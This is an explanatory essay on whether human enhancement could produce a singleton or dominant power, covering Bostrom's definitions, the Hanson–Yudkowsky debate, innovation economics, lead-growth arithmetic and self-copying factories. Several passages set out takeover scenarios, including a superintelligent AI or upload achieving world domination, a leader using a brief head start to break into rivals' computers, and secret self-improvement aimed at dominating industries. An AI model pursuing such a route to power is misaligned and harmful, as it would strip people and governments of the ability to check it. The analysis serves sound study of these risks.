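# Would market competition prevent a single dominant power after human enhancement, and could a small group of augmented humans be trusted to serve humanity?

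## What is a singleton, and why does human enhancement raise the question?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. Since the late 1990s, writers on the long-term future have used it to ask whether power will stay divided among many states, firms and people or end up in one place. Human enhancement raises this question because it could make gaps in ability between people far wider than today's. If a few people could out-think and out-invent everyone else, they might gather enough power that nobody could stop them. Or trade, rivalry and politics might restrain them, as they have restrained many ambitious groups before.

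Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gives the agency two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Whether something counts as a singleton depends on its domain. Two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect each other, while a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

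Seven years earlier, in *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, a message to an internet mailing list, Bostrom (1998) described a singleton more simply, as a power that faces no external competition, so that only physical nature and its own standards limit its behaviour. The two definitions cover mostly the same cases, but some powers meet only the earlier one. An example would be a world federation that has no rivals but whose provinces ignore its taxes and redraw their own borders. It would not meet the 2005 definition because it controls little of what happens inside it. The later definition also covers internal threats, which matter a good deal when the power is a group of people who might quarrel among themselves or face a revolt.

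Bostrom's prediction also changed. His singleton thesis of 1998 was that a permanent singleton would form in the "non-distant future". His singleton hypothesis of 2005 is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form one, with no guarantee that it will be permanent. He thought a singleton might last forever if surveillance and similar technologies let it stop every internal challenger. He called the hypothesis an open question and judged it more likely true than not. This weaker claim is easier to believe but harder to test, because no length of time without a singleton would refute it.

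### What the term leaves open

The term "singleton" covers more than a single, bad ruler. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine so powerful that no one could thwart its plans. He also includes an upload, which is a human mind copied from a brain and run on a computer, if its owner or the upload itself enhanced it to superintelligence and it then achieved world domination.

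Bostrom (1998), in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, told the same mailing list that a singleton need not be one mind and could contain many independent minds, including human ones. He was still looking for a really good definition, but said the idea had more to do with global efficiency. A race to colonise space in which the competitors burn up most of what they reach would not fit, because it would be wasteful for everyone. He left open what the efficiency should serve, though one possible goal was to let people pursue their own aims without coercion. By 2005 he had replaced efficiency with the ability to solve global coordination problems, which all singletons share on this later account. These are situations in which everyone would gain if all held back, but each actor alone has reason not to. A particular singleton may still be slow and bureaucratic.

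Competition can also continue inside a singleton. Bostrom made this point in a September 1998 message correcting Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then writing about self-improving artificial intelligence and had taken the singleton thesis to imply a world without competition. Bostrom answered that a singleton could choose to keep a tooth-and-claw ecology within its borders. Similarly, a country with fierce markets and contested elections still has one government. Lively markets after human enhancement would therefore not show that power had stayed divided. Power would be divided only if some rival at the top could refuse the strongest party's orders.

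Bostrom treats a world government as one of many types of singleton, and he allows that a universal moral code could be another. If the code told its followers to favour one another, then once enough agents had adopted it and could check on each other, the holdouts would gain by joining, and the code might spread to everyone without any central authority. Readers of Yudkowsky's *Singletons Rule OK* (2008) argued over this case, and one objected that so broad a definition makes the present world a singleton already. In his note, however, Bostrom requires the code to be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society. Present international norms fall well short of that, because states arm against each other and no one can make them stop. The objection still has some force, since coordination comes in degrees and Bostrom sets no threshold. For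 augmented humans, the more relevant case is the simpler one of a group or organisation that can overrule all others.

### Divided power, decisive leads and augmented people

The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar outcome, a lasting state in which two or more independent powers exist and none can overrule the others. A ten-year rivalry that ends with one winner does not count, because it results in a singleton.

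A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. In 2005, Bostrom wrote that a "decisive lead" might come from a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or in molecular manufacturing, the hypothetical production of goods by machines that place atoms or molecules precisely and can build copies of themselves. The leader could then use its superiority to keep everyone else from catching up. The holder of such an advantage is not necessarily a singleton, because it might decline to use the advantage.

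An augmented human is a person whose mental abilities technology has raised well beyond the present human range. Coffee and good schooling do not count. Several routes might lead there:

- Parents could select embryos, or have doctors edit their genes, for traits linked to higher intelligence.
- Drugs or other biological treatments could strengthen memory and attention in adults.
- Implants could connect a living brain directly to computers.
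- Uploading could move a mind onto hardware that might run it faster than any brain and make copies of it.

A cabal is a small closed group of augmented humans who act together and hold, or could take, dominant power. The word usually suggests a plot, but here a cabal may have good or bad intentions. Which is more likely is a separate question from whether the cabal can gain dominant power.

### Where the debate arose

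The argument began among the Extropians, a loose group of technological optimists, most of them libertarian, who used a mailing list in the 1990s to discuss how people might overcome their biological limits. Much of their discussion concerned the "singularity", mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's idea that creating greater-than-human intelligence would bring changes too profound for existing ways of thinking about the future. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson complained that conversations about the idea rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and anyone could join an open discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998. Bostrom's definition of a singleton is dated 8 September, within those two weeks. Contributors were already asking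 whether knowledge would spread fast enough to keep a small group from getting far ahead of everyone else. A selection of the comments was published as a book chapter, *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* by Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013).

Bostrom published informal remarks on singletons in 2002 and wrote them up as a note in 2005. Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in late 2008 in a long exchange of blog posts, now collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They mainly discussed artificial intelligence and, to a lesser extent, uploads. Hanson thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly, and without warning, go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He understood Yudkowsky to put the chance above 10%.

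Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose staff would improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve them again, and keep the results private until the company could suddenly enter and dominate most industries. The same mechanism applies to human enhancement, except that the tool being improved would be the researcher's own mind. Cleverer people might find the next enhancement sooner, apply it to themselves, and use their greater ability to find another.

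Hanson compared the imaginary case with a real one. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to augment human intellect, and by 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart saw early that computers were unusually good at helping people make better computers. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without coming close to displacing anyone. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so a few brilliant people with a head start do not get far alone. Yudkowsky thought the outcome depended on how quickly a competitor could use its output to improve itself further, and cited the rise of the human brain as a case where this loop did lead to a takeover.

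Engelbart's story is good evidence that an early start with excellent tools is not enough. It is weaker evidence about enhancement in the stricter sense, because his tools did not change their users' brains. Conclusions about AI do not automatically apply to enhancement either. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) conceded that his account of a self-improving AI and its conclusions would be irrelevant if the great change came through neurological enhancement.

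### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Predicting whether one power will emerge means looking at things like the speed of research, the ease of copying and the reactions of rivals. Whether a particular group deserves trust is a separate question about its motives, and about what anyone could do if those motives turned out to be bad.

Hanson and Yudkowsky themselves had a misunderstanding over the difference between dominance and bad conduct. In November 2008, Hanson listed conditions under which the best competitor in a new technology would far outstrip the rest, and he called an innovation "unfriendly" if it let one competitor dominate. Yudkowsky objected that he used the word for values and conduct. A mind more powerful than any other could be perfectly friendly, he wrote, if it did not go around killing people or telling them what to do. Hanson apologised and reworded his sentence.

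The dispute resumed two weeks later, when Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's talk of "winner-take-all" technologies. Hanson argued that if everything is at stake, winner-take-all amounts to total war, and it hardly matters to the losers whether the winner shoots them or lets them starve. Yudkowsky answered the next day that a technology is winner-take-all if it tends to leave some local actor with the option of becoming a singleton. He insisted that this was a fact about the technology, not a moral stance, since the actor might decline the option or take it and harm nobody. Hanson granted that people might want a singleton if they could choose the kind, but he worried about the war it might take to create one.

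Whether an augmented group would dominate is a separate question from whether it would serve humanity. Suppose a clinic augments two hundred people, who then act as a group. They may or may not have rivals of similar strength, and outsiders may do well or badly in either case.

| | Outsiders do well | Outsiders suffer |
|---|---|---|
| **One power** | The two hundred can overrule every government. They prevent wars and otherwise leave people's property, votes and habits alone. | The two hundred can overrule every government. They take most of the land and energy, and nobody can make them give it back. |
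| **Several powers** | Three other clinics augment groups of equal strength. All four groups need the same courts and customers, and competition makes the treatment cheap. | Three other clinics augment groups of equal strength. The four groups arm against each other and fight over places where unaugmented people live. |

Whether the two hundred would end up in charge and whether they are decent people are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other. Even if we knew they had no rivals, we would still need to know whether they were decent to tell which of the upper cells the world was in.

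Hanson hopes for the outcome in the lower left. He observed that most conflicts in present society take place within systems of peace and property, where winners rarely do others much harm by spending their gains. Yudkowsky expected divided power to end in the lower right. Actors who can each attack any other would spend enormous resources on defence, and nobody could stop the cruellest of them from torturing captive minds in private. A reader answered that a hundred concerned neighbours with weapons could easily stop such a person. Yudkowsky replied that they would first have to find out what he was doing. Another reader feared absolute power so much that he preferred contending powers, even with many incidental casualties, to any singleton he could think of. He thought a tyrant would sooner or later take control of a singleton, and that freedom would then be unlikely to return. These people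 disagree about how the powerful would behave at least as much as about their number.

The questions are still related in practice. Yudkowsky noted that competitors who do not want a superior position will probably not reach one, so motives have some influence on who wins. The number of powers also affects how much harm a misjudgement of character would do. People living under one bad state among many can sometimes emigrate or hope that a rival will overtake it, but Bostrom points out that they would have neither option under a bad singleton.

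## Why might market competition keep power divided?

Hanson's economic case for divided power starts from how little any one group can make for itself. In his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky* (autarky means self-sufficiency), he pointed out that until a few centuries ago a small tribe could produce nearly everything it used. Today a factory buys parts from distant places, and the makers of those parts buy their materials from elsewhere. All this transport seems extravagant, but the gains from specialisation far outweigh its cost. Hanson thought that futurists forget this and imagine the powers of the future as something like a self-sufficient tribe.

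Hanson said that a "local singularity", a sudden takeover by a small group, requires a very unusual technology. Progress in the group's field would have to depend only on advances in that same field, and a few researchers would have to be able to keep producing those advances at will. That progress would also have to be enough to take over the world. He wrote that the world had not yet seen a technology like this. He later illustrated this kind of takeover with an imaginary company, UberTool.

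A company that learned to make its researchers much cleverer would still need scanners, chips, chemicals and electricity, which a lead in brain science would not provide. If it bought them, its suppliers would share in its gains and could refuse to sell. If it made them itself, its best researchers would spend their time on problems that other firms solved long ago. As Hanson put it, small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but small groups that trade are too, and they remain far ahead.

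He applied the same reasoning to molecular manufacturing. Manufacturing made up about 15% of economic output at the time, and the machines and buildings it used made up about 5%. Precise control of atoms could directly lower the cost of only that 5%. Making the rest cheap would require automating the whole process, including quality control, waste handling and error correction.

Hanson argued in his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky that even a fully automatic factory need not make everything on site, since different groups could each automate one stage and ship the results to each other. Yudkowsky replied that advanced factories might be self-contained, just as an ordinary computer does its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised machines, although sending data costs almost nothing. He admitted that the example proved nothing, and it is now out of date, because people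 routinely send heavy computations to distant data centres full of specialised chips. Hanson answered that computing and manufacturing were probably each well adapted to current circumstances, and he doubted that anyone knew which way future circumstances would push them.

### Secrets, small steps and races

A group with a valuable discovery also has to decide whether to sell it. After reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson asked on his blog, Overcoming Bias, how one small project could innovate faster than the rest of the world put together. Teams that find an improvement usually sell access to it, which pays for their next project but lets others build on the work. A project that hides its results avoids helping rivals but gives up the income. Chris Hibbert, a reader of the autarky essay, had told Hanson in 2000 that people depend on each other for inventions as well as for goods.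 But a hidden laboratory can still read what everyone else publishes, so it mainly loses customers and partners.

Secrets also leak, and in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson thought they leak more than they once did. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, whereas far more competitors survived the rise of farming and industry. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information spreading more easily, partly because competitors now share more standards. A leaked design is much more useful to a rival whose equipment already works the same way.

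Even a perfect secret may not be worth much by itself. Industry, for example, needed thousands of inventions and is spread across thousands of places. Hanson compared the fear of a single all-conquering project to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal, and who imagines a blacksmith forging an industry and using it to rule the town. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2016) wrote up, he gave the modern example of Google, whose software gave it a large advantage within its industry, but a small one compared with the world economy.

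Hanson uses "intelligence" to mean being good at many mental tasks. He thinks each task draws on many separate parts of the mind, so there is no single place to improve intelligence. His argument is less convincing for augmented humans than for software written from scratch. A human brain already has all the parts, and a treatment that made them all work somewhat better would not need a separate invention for each, though nobody knows whether such a treatment exists.

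Hanson makes a partial exception for uploads, or brain emulations. An emulation that almost works is not very useful, so the last step could bring a sudden gain. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he wrote that technologies rarely advance in very large jumps, rarely improve abilities across the board, and, when powerful, rarely stay secret within one project for long. A technology with all three features would be rarer still. The first working upload might well have the first two, so the main doubt would be whether one project could keep it secret for long.

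Competition can also eliminate the extra profit from winning by pushing companies to start too early. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson observed that hardly anyone owns long-term rights to a future project, so anyone may prepare to build a new kind of car or colonise the Moon. Suppose an enhancement treatment would earn 40% a year if every company waited ten years for cheaper equipment, while ordinary investments earn 5%. If latecomers get little, no company can safely wait ten years, because a rival could start after nine, and that rival has to worry about another starting after eight. Eventually, some company starts when the treatment is expected to earn only about 5%, and everyone loses the extra value of waiting.

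This limits what investors can expect to gain from entering a race, but not what the winner holds afterwards. One of Hanson's examples is Microsoft, whose position in personal computer operating systems gave it the right to many very attractive investments. Its early competitors had tried harder because they foresaw that prize, but Microsoft still ended up dominant. The argument also assumes that people foresee the prize. If a clinic discovers a treatment that nobody expected, rivals will not have used up its gains by racing to develop it.

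A winner may still run into bottlenecks. Hanson noted that free electricity generation would change the economy only slightly in the short term, because consumers pay mostly for delivery. Similarly, researchers who think ten times faster would still have to wait for cells to grow and for regulators to approve trials.

### How much innovators keep

Hanson's growth model includes "internality", the share of an investment's return that the investor keeps. He set it somewhat arbitrarily at 50%, which implies that investment in 1995 returned about 10% a year in total, of which investors received 5%. With ordinary attitudes to risk, explosive growth is possible in the model only if investors keep less than the full return, so that investment on balance benefits other people too.

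The economist William Nordhaus estimated the corresponding share for innovation, using a method summarized in *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. When a firm finds a cheaper way to make something, it can hold its price and keep the saving, or competition can force the price down so that customers get it. Nordhaus looked for profits above the normal return on investment and risk-taking, which he called Schumpeterian profits after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. In his model, their size depends on how fast innovation raises productivity, what fraction of the benefit innovators capture in the first year, and how quickly that fraction shrinks as patents expire and imitators arrive.

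Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming since the Second World War kept 7% of an innovation's benefit in the first year, and that this share shrank by 20% a year. For every dollar of annual benefit, an innovator would therefore keep 7 cents in the first year, less than 6 in the second and less than 5 in the third, while society continued to enjoy the improvement. Over the whole life of an innovation, the innovator's share came to about 2.2%. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators capture only a tiny fraction of the benefit.

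Investors have sometimes expected companies to keep a far larger share of the benefits of innovation. Between 1995 and 2000, the stock market value of computer, software and telecommunications companies rose by roughly $6 trillion. Nordhaus calculated that this increase would make sense if those companies could keep 90% of the benefits of a burst of innovation. His own estimates justified an increase of about $400 billion.

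The share of the gain that innovators keep varies a great deal by industry. Weather forecasters keep almost none of the gain from better forecasts, which rest on public knowledge, while drug companies with strong patents may keep a large part of the gain from their drugs. The developer of a patented enhancement drug would therefore keep more of the gain than the developer of a training method that anyone could read about.

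Nordhaus's figure is good evidence that innovation usually enriches outsiders, but weaker evidence that no innovator could become dominant. It averages a great many firms, and a takeover would need only one exception. A small share can also be a huge sum, since 2.2% of $10 trillion is $220 billion. Most importantly, the estimate comes from an economy in which firms sell what they invent. A company like UberTool would sell almost none of its improvements, so others would gain much less than usual from buying or copying them.

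### Trade between unequal producers

Lower prices help only people who have something to spend, so people without augmentation would still need a way to earn a living, even if augmented people were better at every kind of work. The economist David Ricardo's 1817 theory of comparative advantage gives a reason to expect that the two groups would still trade.

Suppose an augmented woman can make 60 sensors or 30 baskets of food in a day, and an ordinary man can make 2 sensors or 4 baskets. She is better at both, but she gives up 2 sensors for each basket she makes, while he gives up only half a sensor. Both therefore gain if he trades baskets to her for between half a sensor and 2 sensors each. Say they agree on 1 sensor per basket, and each wants 2 baskets a day.

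| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| **Augmented woman** | 56 sensors, 2 baskets | 58 sensors, 2 baskets |
| **Ordinary man** | 1 sensor, 2 baskets | 2 sensors, 2 baskets |

With trade, she makes only sensors and he makes only food. He ends up with twice as many sensors, and she gets 2 more than before.

The example also shows that he depends on their trade much more than she does. If trade stops, he loses half of his sensors and she loses about 3% of hers, so threatening a boycott would not restrain her much. Trade would restrain an augmented group only if the group needed things it could not make for itself at a reasonable cost. Hanson's argument therefore relies heavily on the worldwide division of labour, with its thousands of specialised inputs, and not just on the gains from swapping two goods.

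The table compares trade with isolation, but not with theft. Suppose the woman could take the man's field, put her machines on it and earn the equivalent of 10 sensors a day after paying for guards. Trading with him earns her only 2, so she would do better to take the field. Comparative advantage assumes that property is secure, which in practice means that somebody can make her lose more than she gains by taking it.

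A man whose property is secure may still earn too little to live on. Suppose he rents a field and needs 2 baskets of food a day to survive. Someone builds a machine that grows 12 baskets a day on the same land and costs the equivalent of 3 baskets a day to run. Its operator can offer the landowner up to 9 baskets a day in rent, while the man can grow only 4. He loses the field and has to look for other work. If another machine can do that work for the equivalent of 1 basket a day, no employer will pay him more than that. Because he still has a comparative advantage in something, somebody will hire him at a low enough wage, but that wage is half of what he needs. If he had owned the field, he could have lived well on the rent.

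Hanson expects something like this with uploads. In the smooth version of the transition he described in 2008, upload workers gradually displace human workers as computers become cheaper. People who could no longer live on their wages would need land, shares or public support. Their survival would depend on whether the powerful respected their property or kept paying the taxes that supported them.

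### When competition concentrates

Competition can leave a market with a few very large sellers. One reason is economies of scale, which make each unit cheaper as a firm produces more. Suppose an enhancement treatment costs $1 billion to develop and $1,000 to give to each patient. A company with 100,000 patients must charge $11,000 each to break even, while one with 10 million patients can charge $1,100. A better-known company that attracts more patients may therefore drive out a rival whose treatment is just as good.

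Network effects work similarly. People may prefer a product simply because others use it, as they would if brain implants could exchange thoughts only with implants of the same make. Hanson's 2008 list of conditions that favour a runaway winner included network effects and cumulative advantage, where earlier wins make later ones easier. His case for divided power therefore rests on a judgement that leaks, shared standards and mutual dependence will outweigh these forces.

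*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) is a much-discussed attempt to measure market power. The economists studied markups, meaning how far a firm's price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit. Firms do not report that cost, so the economists inferred it from accounts. They divided each firm's sales by its spending on inputs that it can easily adjust, then multiplied the result by an estimate of how strongly output responds to those inputs. For example, a firm with sales of $150 million, input spending of $100 million and a response of 0.9 would have a markup of 1.35, meaning its price is 35% above the cost of producing one more unit.

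"The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications" reports that the average markup among publicly traded American firms rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016, while the median did not change. A small number of firms raised their markups sharply, and sales shifted towards large firms with high markups. Profits rose from about 1% of sales to about 8%, so the higher markups did more than cover overhead, which rose from 15% to 21% of total costs.

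The size of this increase is now in serious doubt. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment under the same title, found that the original calculations left out 27% of the available observations, an omission not disclosed in the article. With those observations restored, markups rose more slowly until 2008 and then jumped, almost entirely because of finance and insurance. Much of the jump was due to accounting, since the data count a lender's interest income as sales but usually exclude its interest payments from costs. By this method, the mortgage company Fannie Mae had a markup of 2,130% in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average markup rose only from just under 30% in the mid-1980s to about 35% in 2016.

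De Loecker and his colleagues replied that a few unusual drug companies accounted for the new results. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole drug industry and found much the same pattern, which is a strong answer. The economists Baker and Scott Morton still defend the broader claim that market power has grown, because several studies with very different methods had supported it.

The original finding that sales moved towards firms with high markups survived the correction. This is more relevant to the division of power than the average, because it suggests that the gap between some firms and the rest is growing. The cause of the shift also matters. Miller (2024), in *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power*, reviewed long-run studies of particular industries and found that they pointed to technology rather than weak antitrust enforcement. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey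 (2021), in *Quantifying Market Power and Business Dynamism in the Macroeconomy*, concluded that changes in both technology and market structure were needed to explain the data. If technology is a large part of the cause, a technology that widened the differences in ability between people might well widen the gap between firms further.

Hanson took a milder view of an early version of the markup study. According to an article from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, the economist Noah Smith understood him to be saying that rising markups reflected monopolistic competition rather than barriers that keep newcomers out. Under monopolistic competition, many firms sell somewhat different products and new firms can still enter. Smith objected that this is also inefficient. He was right, but an inefficient market can still have many independent sellers, and even a 61% markup gives a firm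 far less power than it would need to overrule everyone else.

The more worrying route to dominance is political. *Dominant Firms in the Digital Age*, a January 2026 lecture by Eeckhout (2026), describes a vicious circle in which market power brings profits, profits pay for lobbying, and lobbying brings favourable regulation that adds to market power. Eeckhout notes that the dominant industries of 1900, such as railways, electricity and the telegraph, are all regulated utilities now, but by his account it took two wars and the Great Depression to undo their market power.

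### Why markets cannot rule out conquest

Competition restrains sellers because customers can go elsewhere. A company that overcharges for enhancement loses business to a cheaper one. But competition doesn't restrain a company that can stop customers from leaving, for example by using its own army to close the cheaper company down.

Hanson recognised this problem when he discussed private law in *Dreams of Autarky*. Some libertarians had proposed that people choose among competing legal services, which would negotiate treaties with each other. Hanson thought it reasonable to fear that these services would collude and divide territory into exclusive areas to exploit, as private "protection agencies" have often done. Customers cannot count on competition to protect them from firms that sell force.

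His hopes for upload companies also depend on what those companies expect of each other. He wanted them to seek profits for their shareholders and let themselves depend on each other because they expected other firms to do the same. A company that expected an attack would have good reason to stockpile supplies, make its own parts and keep its discoveries secret. Each step would weaken the mutual dependence that he hoped would keep it peaceful.

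Hanson accepted that this could go badly wrong. If one group suddenly made the last breakthrough in uploading when computers were already far cheaper than human labour, he wrote, it could gain enormous wealth. If it also believed it was fighting a total war, it might devote itself to turning the breakthrough into an overwhelming military advantage. He advised against careless talk of total war because he thought such a war exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it. This advice is sensible but relies on people's restraint rather than on market pressure.

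Governments also policed the peaceful markets that Hanson draws on. A government is normally the only power that can overrule everyone else within its borders, and it uses that power to stop companies from robbing each other. The history of those markets can explain why clever firms rarely conquer their competitors while the police and courts are stronger than they are. It is much weaker evidence about a group that could defeat or take over the government. Such a group might keep trading for years, because trade would still make it richer, but nobody could make it obey a court that ruled against it.

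## When does a lead in research and manufacturing become dominance?

An augmented group could defeat a government only if it were far ahead in what it could make and do. Firms and countries often get ahead of each other, but usually not by enough to overrule anyone. How much power a lead brings depends on how fast abilities are growing and how long rivals take to catch up.

### How a lead in time becomes a lead in power

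Suppose a leader and a follower move along the same exponential path, with the follower a fixed time behind. On such a path, each doubling takes the same time, however much the leader already has. If the leader starts at level A and has a doubling time of d, its capability at time t is A × 2^(t/d). The follower has what the leader had one lag earlier, which is A × 2^((t − lag)/d). Dividing the first by the second removes A and t:

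leader ÷ follower = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

The ratio therefore depends on how many doublings fit into the lag.

| Doubling time | Doublings in a one-year lag | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1/15 | 1.05 |
| 1 year | 1 | 2 |
| 1 month | 12 | 4,096 |

A one-year lead is barely noticeable in an economy that grows by just under 5% a year and so doubles in about 15 years. If the economy doubled every month, the same lead would mean that the leader's output was thousands of times the follower's.

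Accelerating growth increases the ratio between the leader's level and the follower's, even if the lag stays the same. Suppose the leader's first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and the fourth six weeks, and a follower grows on the same schedule one year behind. After one year, the leader is at twice the starting level and the follower is still at the starting level, so the ratio is 2. Ten and a half months later, the leader has reached sixteen times the starting level and the follower has not finished its first doubling, so the ratio is more than 8.

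Spillovers narrow the lead by shortening the follower's lag. If ability doubles every month but leaks cut that lag from twelve months to one, the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's falls from 4,096 to 2. To keep the ratio steady as growth speeds up, the lag has to shrink in proportion to the doubling time.

The formula sets no threshold for dominance, and nobody knows what ratio would be enough. It also depends on what is being compared. Readers of Yudkowsky's *Total Nano Domination* (2008), a post in his exchange with Hanson, discussed whether Panama could have conquered the world in 1945 if it alone had had atomic bombs. One reader thought that nobody would have dared to attack Panama, but that even with an infinite lead in this one weapon, it had too few people and too few ways of delivering bombs to take over.

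Another reader pointed out that if intelligence has an upper limit, a leader with a 30-minute head start reaches it only 30 minutes before everyone else. Someone replied that the leader might spend those 30 minutes breaking into its rivals' computers. So a temporary lead can become permanent only if the leader uses it against others while it lasts.

### When one group grows faster than everyone else

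The formula assumes that both sides grow at the same rate. But a group with a new method might grow faster than the rest of the world, and the gap would then keep widening. In a February 1998 exchange on the Extropians list, one contributor imagined using intelligence amplification to earn money for better amplification, while a slightly less bright neighbour fell further behind. Philip Witham replied that the market economy was a powerful equalising force, citing the spread of personal computers.

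If a group produced 1% of world output and doubled its production every year while the rest of the world grew by 3% a year, the group would match the rest of the world's output in about 6.9 years. With world output starting at 100, the two are equal when 2^t = 99 × 1.03^t, so t = ln 99 ÷ (ln 2 − ln 1.03).

| Year | Group's output | Everyone else's output | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
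| 3 | 8 | 108 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 | 115 | 22% |
| 7 | 128 | 122 | 51% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 133 | 89% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 150 | 99% |

The group would match the rest of the world's output in about seven years and produce 99% of the world total in fourteen, provided it has enough land, energy and materials throughout and nobody else learns its method. If everyone else learned the method at the end of the third year and also began to double annually, the group's share would stay at about 7%. If they learned it two years later, its share would stay at about 22%. Keeping the method secret that long would be hard, because by the fifth year the group would be producing 32 times as much as at the start, and people would notice its factories and power lines.

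*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) applies the same idea to whole countries. Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper examines how trade, the spread of technology and resources in space might let one country control more than 99% of world output if it leads in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. That country might then gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

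His scenario relies on growth that speeds up as an economy expands, so a country that is ahead grows faster than the others and its share of world output rises. If every country grew at the same steady percentage, one with 40% of world output would keep 40%.

Davidson calls the analysis speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative. He also sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. That is a large omission, because countries that could see themselves shrinking to less than 1% of the world economy would have years to act. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought that even a small nation could outgrow the rest with a big enough head start, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. An augmented group living inside someone else's country would be easier to stop, because the police could shut down its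 factories.

A country might not need 99% to win a war. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* raised the possibility that having twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. An economy growing at an ordinary 2.3% a year does take about 30 years to double. However, having twice as many of today's aircraft is not the same as having the aircraft of 30 years from now, so the comparison holds only if the extra output comes from better technology.

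### Design and production

Doubling output every year is a demanding assumption for a group whose main advantage is better thinking, because new products have to be built and tested as well as designed.

Suppose a development cycle takes twelve months, half for design and half for production. Designers who work 100 times faster finish their half in less than two days, but production still takes six months, so the whole cycle is only about twice as fast. Even instant design would just double the speed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: if a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. With p at one half and s at 100, the result is 1.98.

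Drug trials can take up an even larger part of the cycle. Sandberg (1999) wrote on the Extropians list that they would take a few years, more likely a decade, however quickly a company invented its drugs. If a drug took two years to design and ten to test, instant design would save only a sixth of the time. Physics has similar delays. A reader of *Total Nano Domination* asked whether faster-than-human uploads would get results any sooner from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

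Clever designers can partly overcome this limit by needing fewer attempts. If an ordinary team needs ten twelve-month cycles to get a product right and an augmented team needs two six-month cycles, the augmented team finishes in one year instead of ten. Better thinking can probably replace physical tests much more often in some fields than in others. This may be common in software but rare in the study of ageing, where researchers have to wait for people to age.

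*Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review, examined the same problem for artificial intelligence. It assessed nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive economic growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive, but it listed physical bottlenecks in production among the open questions. Augmented people would face those bottlenecks too, and augmenting people, unlike building robots, would not increase the number of workers.

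### Factories that copy themselves

A factory that can build another factory could remove much of the production limit. If each factory copies itself every month, a group that starts with one would have two after a month and 4,096 after a year, without waiting for anyone else to build the rest.

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined "replicating assemblers" doing the work of molecular manufacturing. Szabo (1994) reports in *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing* that Drexler later argued his designs could copy themselves quickly because their tiny robot arms would move at very high frequencies. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a version in which no single device can copy itself, but specialised devices can together make every part of the factory. Open Philanthropy found little consensus on whether any of this can be built,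 and noted that such technology would probably make it easier to produce new weapons in quantity from a very small manufacturing base.

In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky asked why a lead in computing had never let one country take over the world. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart bought his chips and electricity from other companies, so his better software could not improve either. A molecular factory might make its own parts and solar cells, and its owner could then improve the whole chain of production without outside help.

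Yudkowsky also gave reasons why this might not produce a takeover. He imagined 100 groups racing to build self-copying machines, with one succeeding a week before the others. By one estimate he cited, some such machines could spread across the Earth in two days. But the first group could not govern anyone unless it also had weapons or a means of surveillance, and designing these might take much longer than a week.

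Yudkowsky also pointed out that machines can be partly self-copying. Suppose a country can buy enough outside parts each year to build 100 complete factories. If its factories make 90% of their own parts, the same purchases are enough for 1,000 factories, and at 99% they are enough for 10,000. What the country can buy still limits the number of factories until they can make everything they need. Rivals would see costs falling before then, and many would be close behind. Because of this, and because design would remain hard, he was willing to believe that nanotechnology might arrive gradually, with no state gaining a sudden advantage.

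A factory that can make anything still needs designs. The Foresight Institute's *The first nanofactories* compares the owner of an advanced nanofactory to someone in 1946 given a modern supercomputer with no software. Yudkowsky thought that someone given a modern computer in 1950 could not take over the world with it, even with many software tools. A nanofactory with a library of finished designs, including designs for power generators and surveillance devices, might be enough to take over the world.

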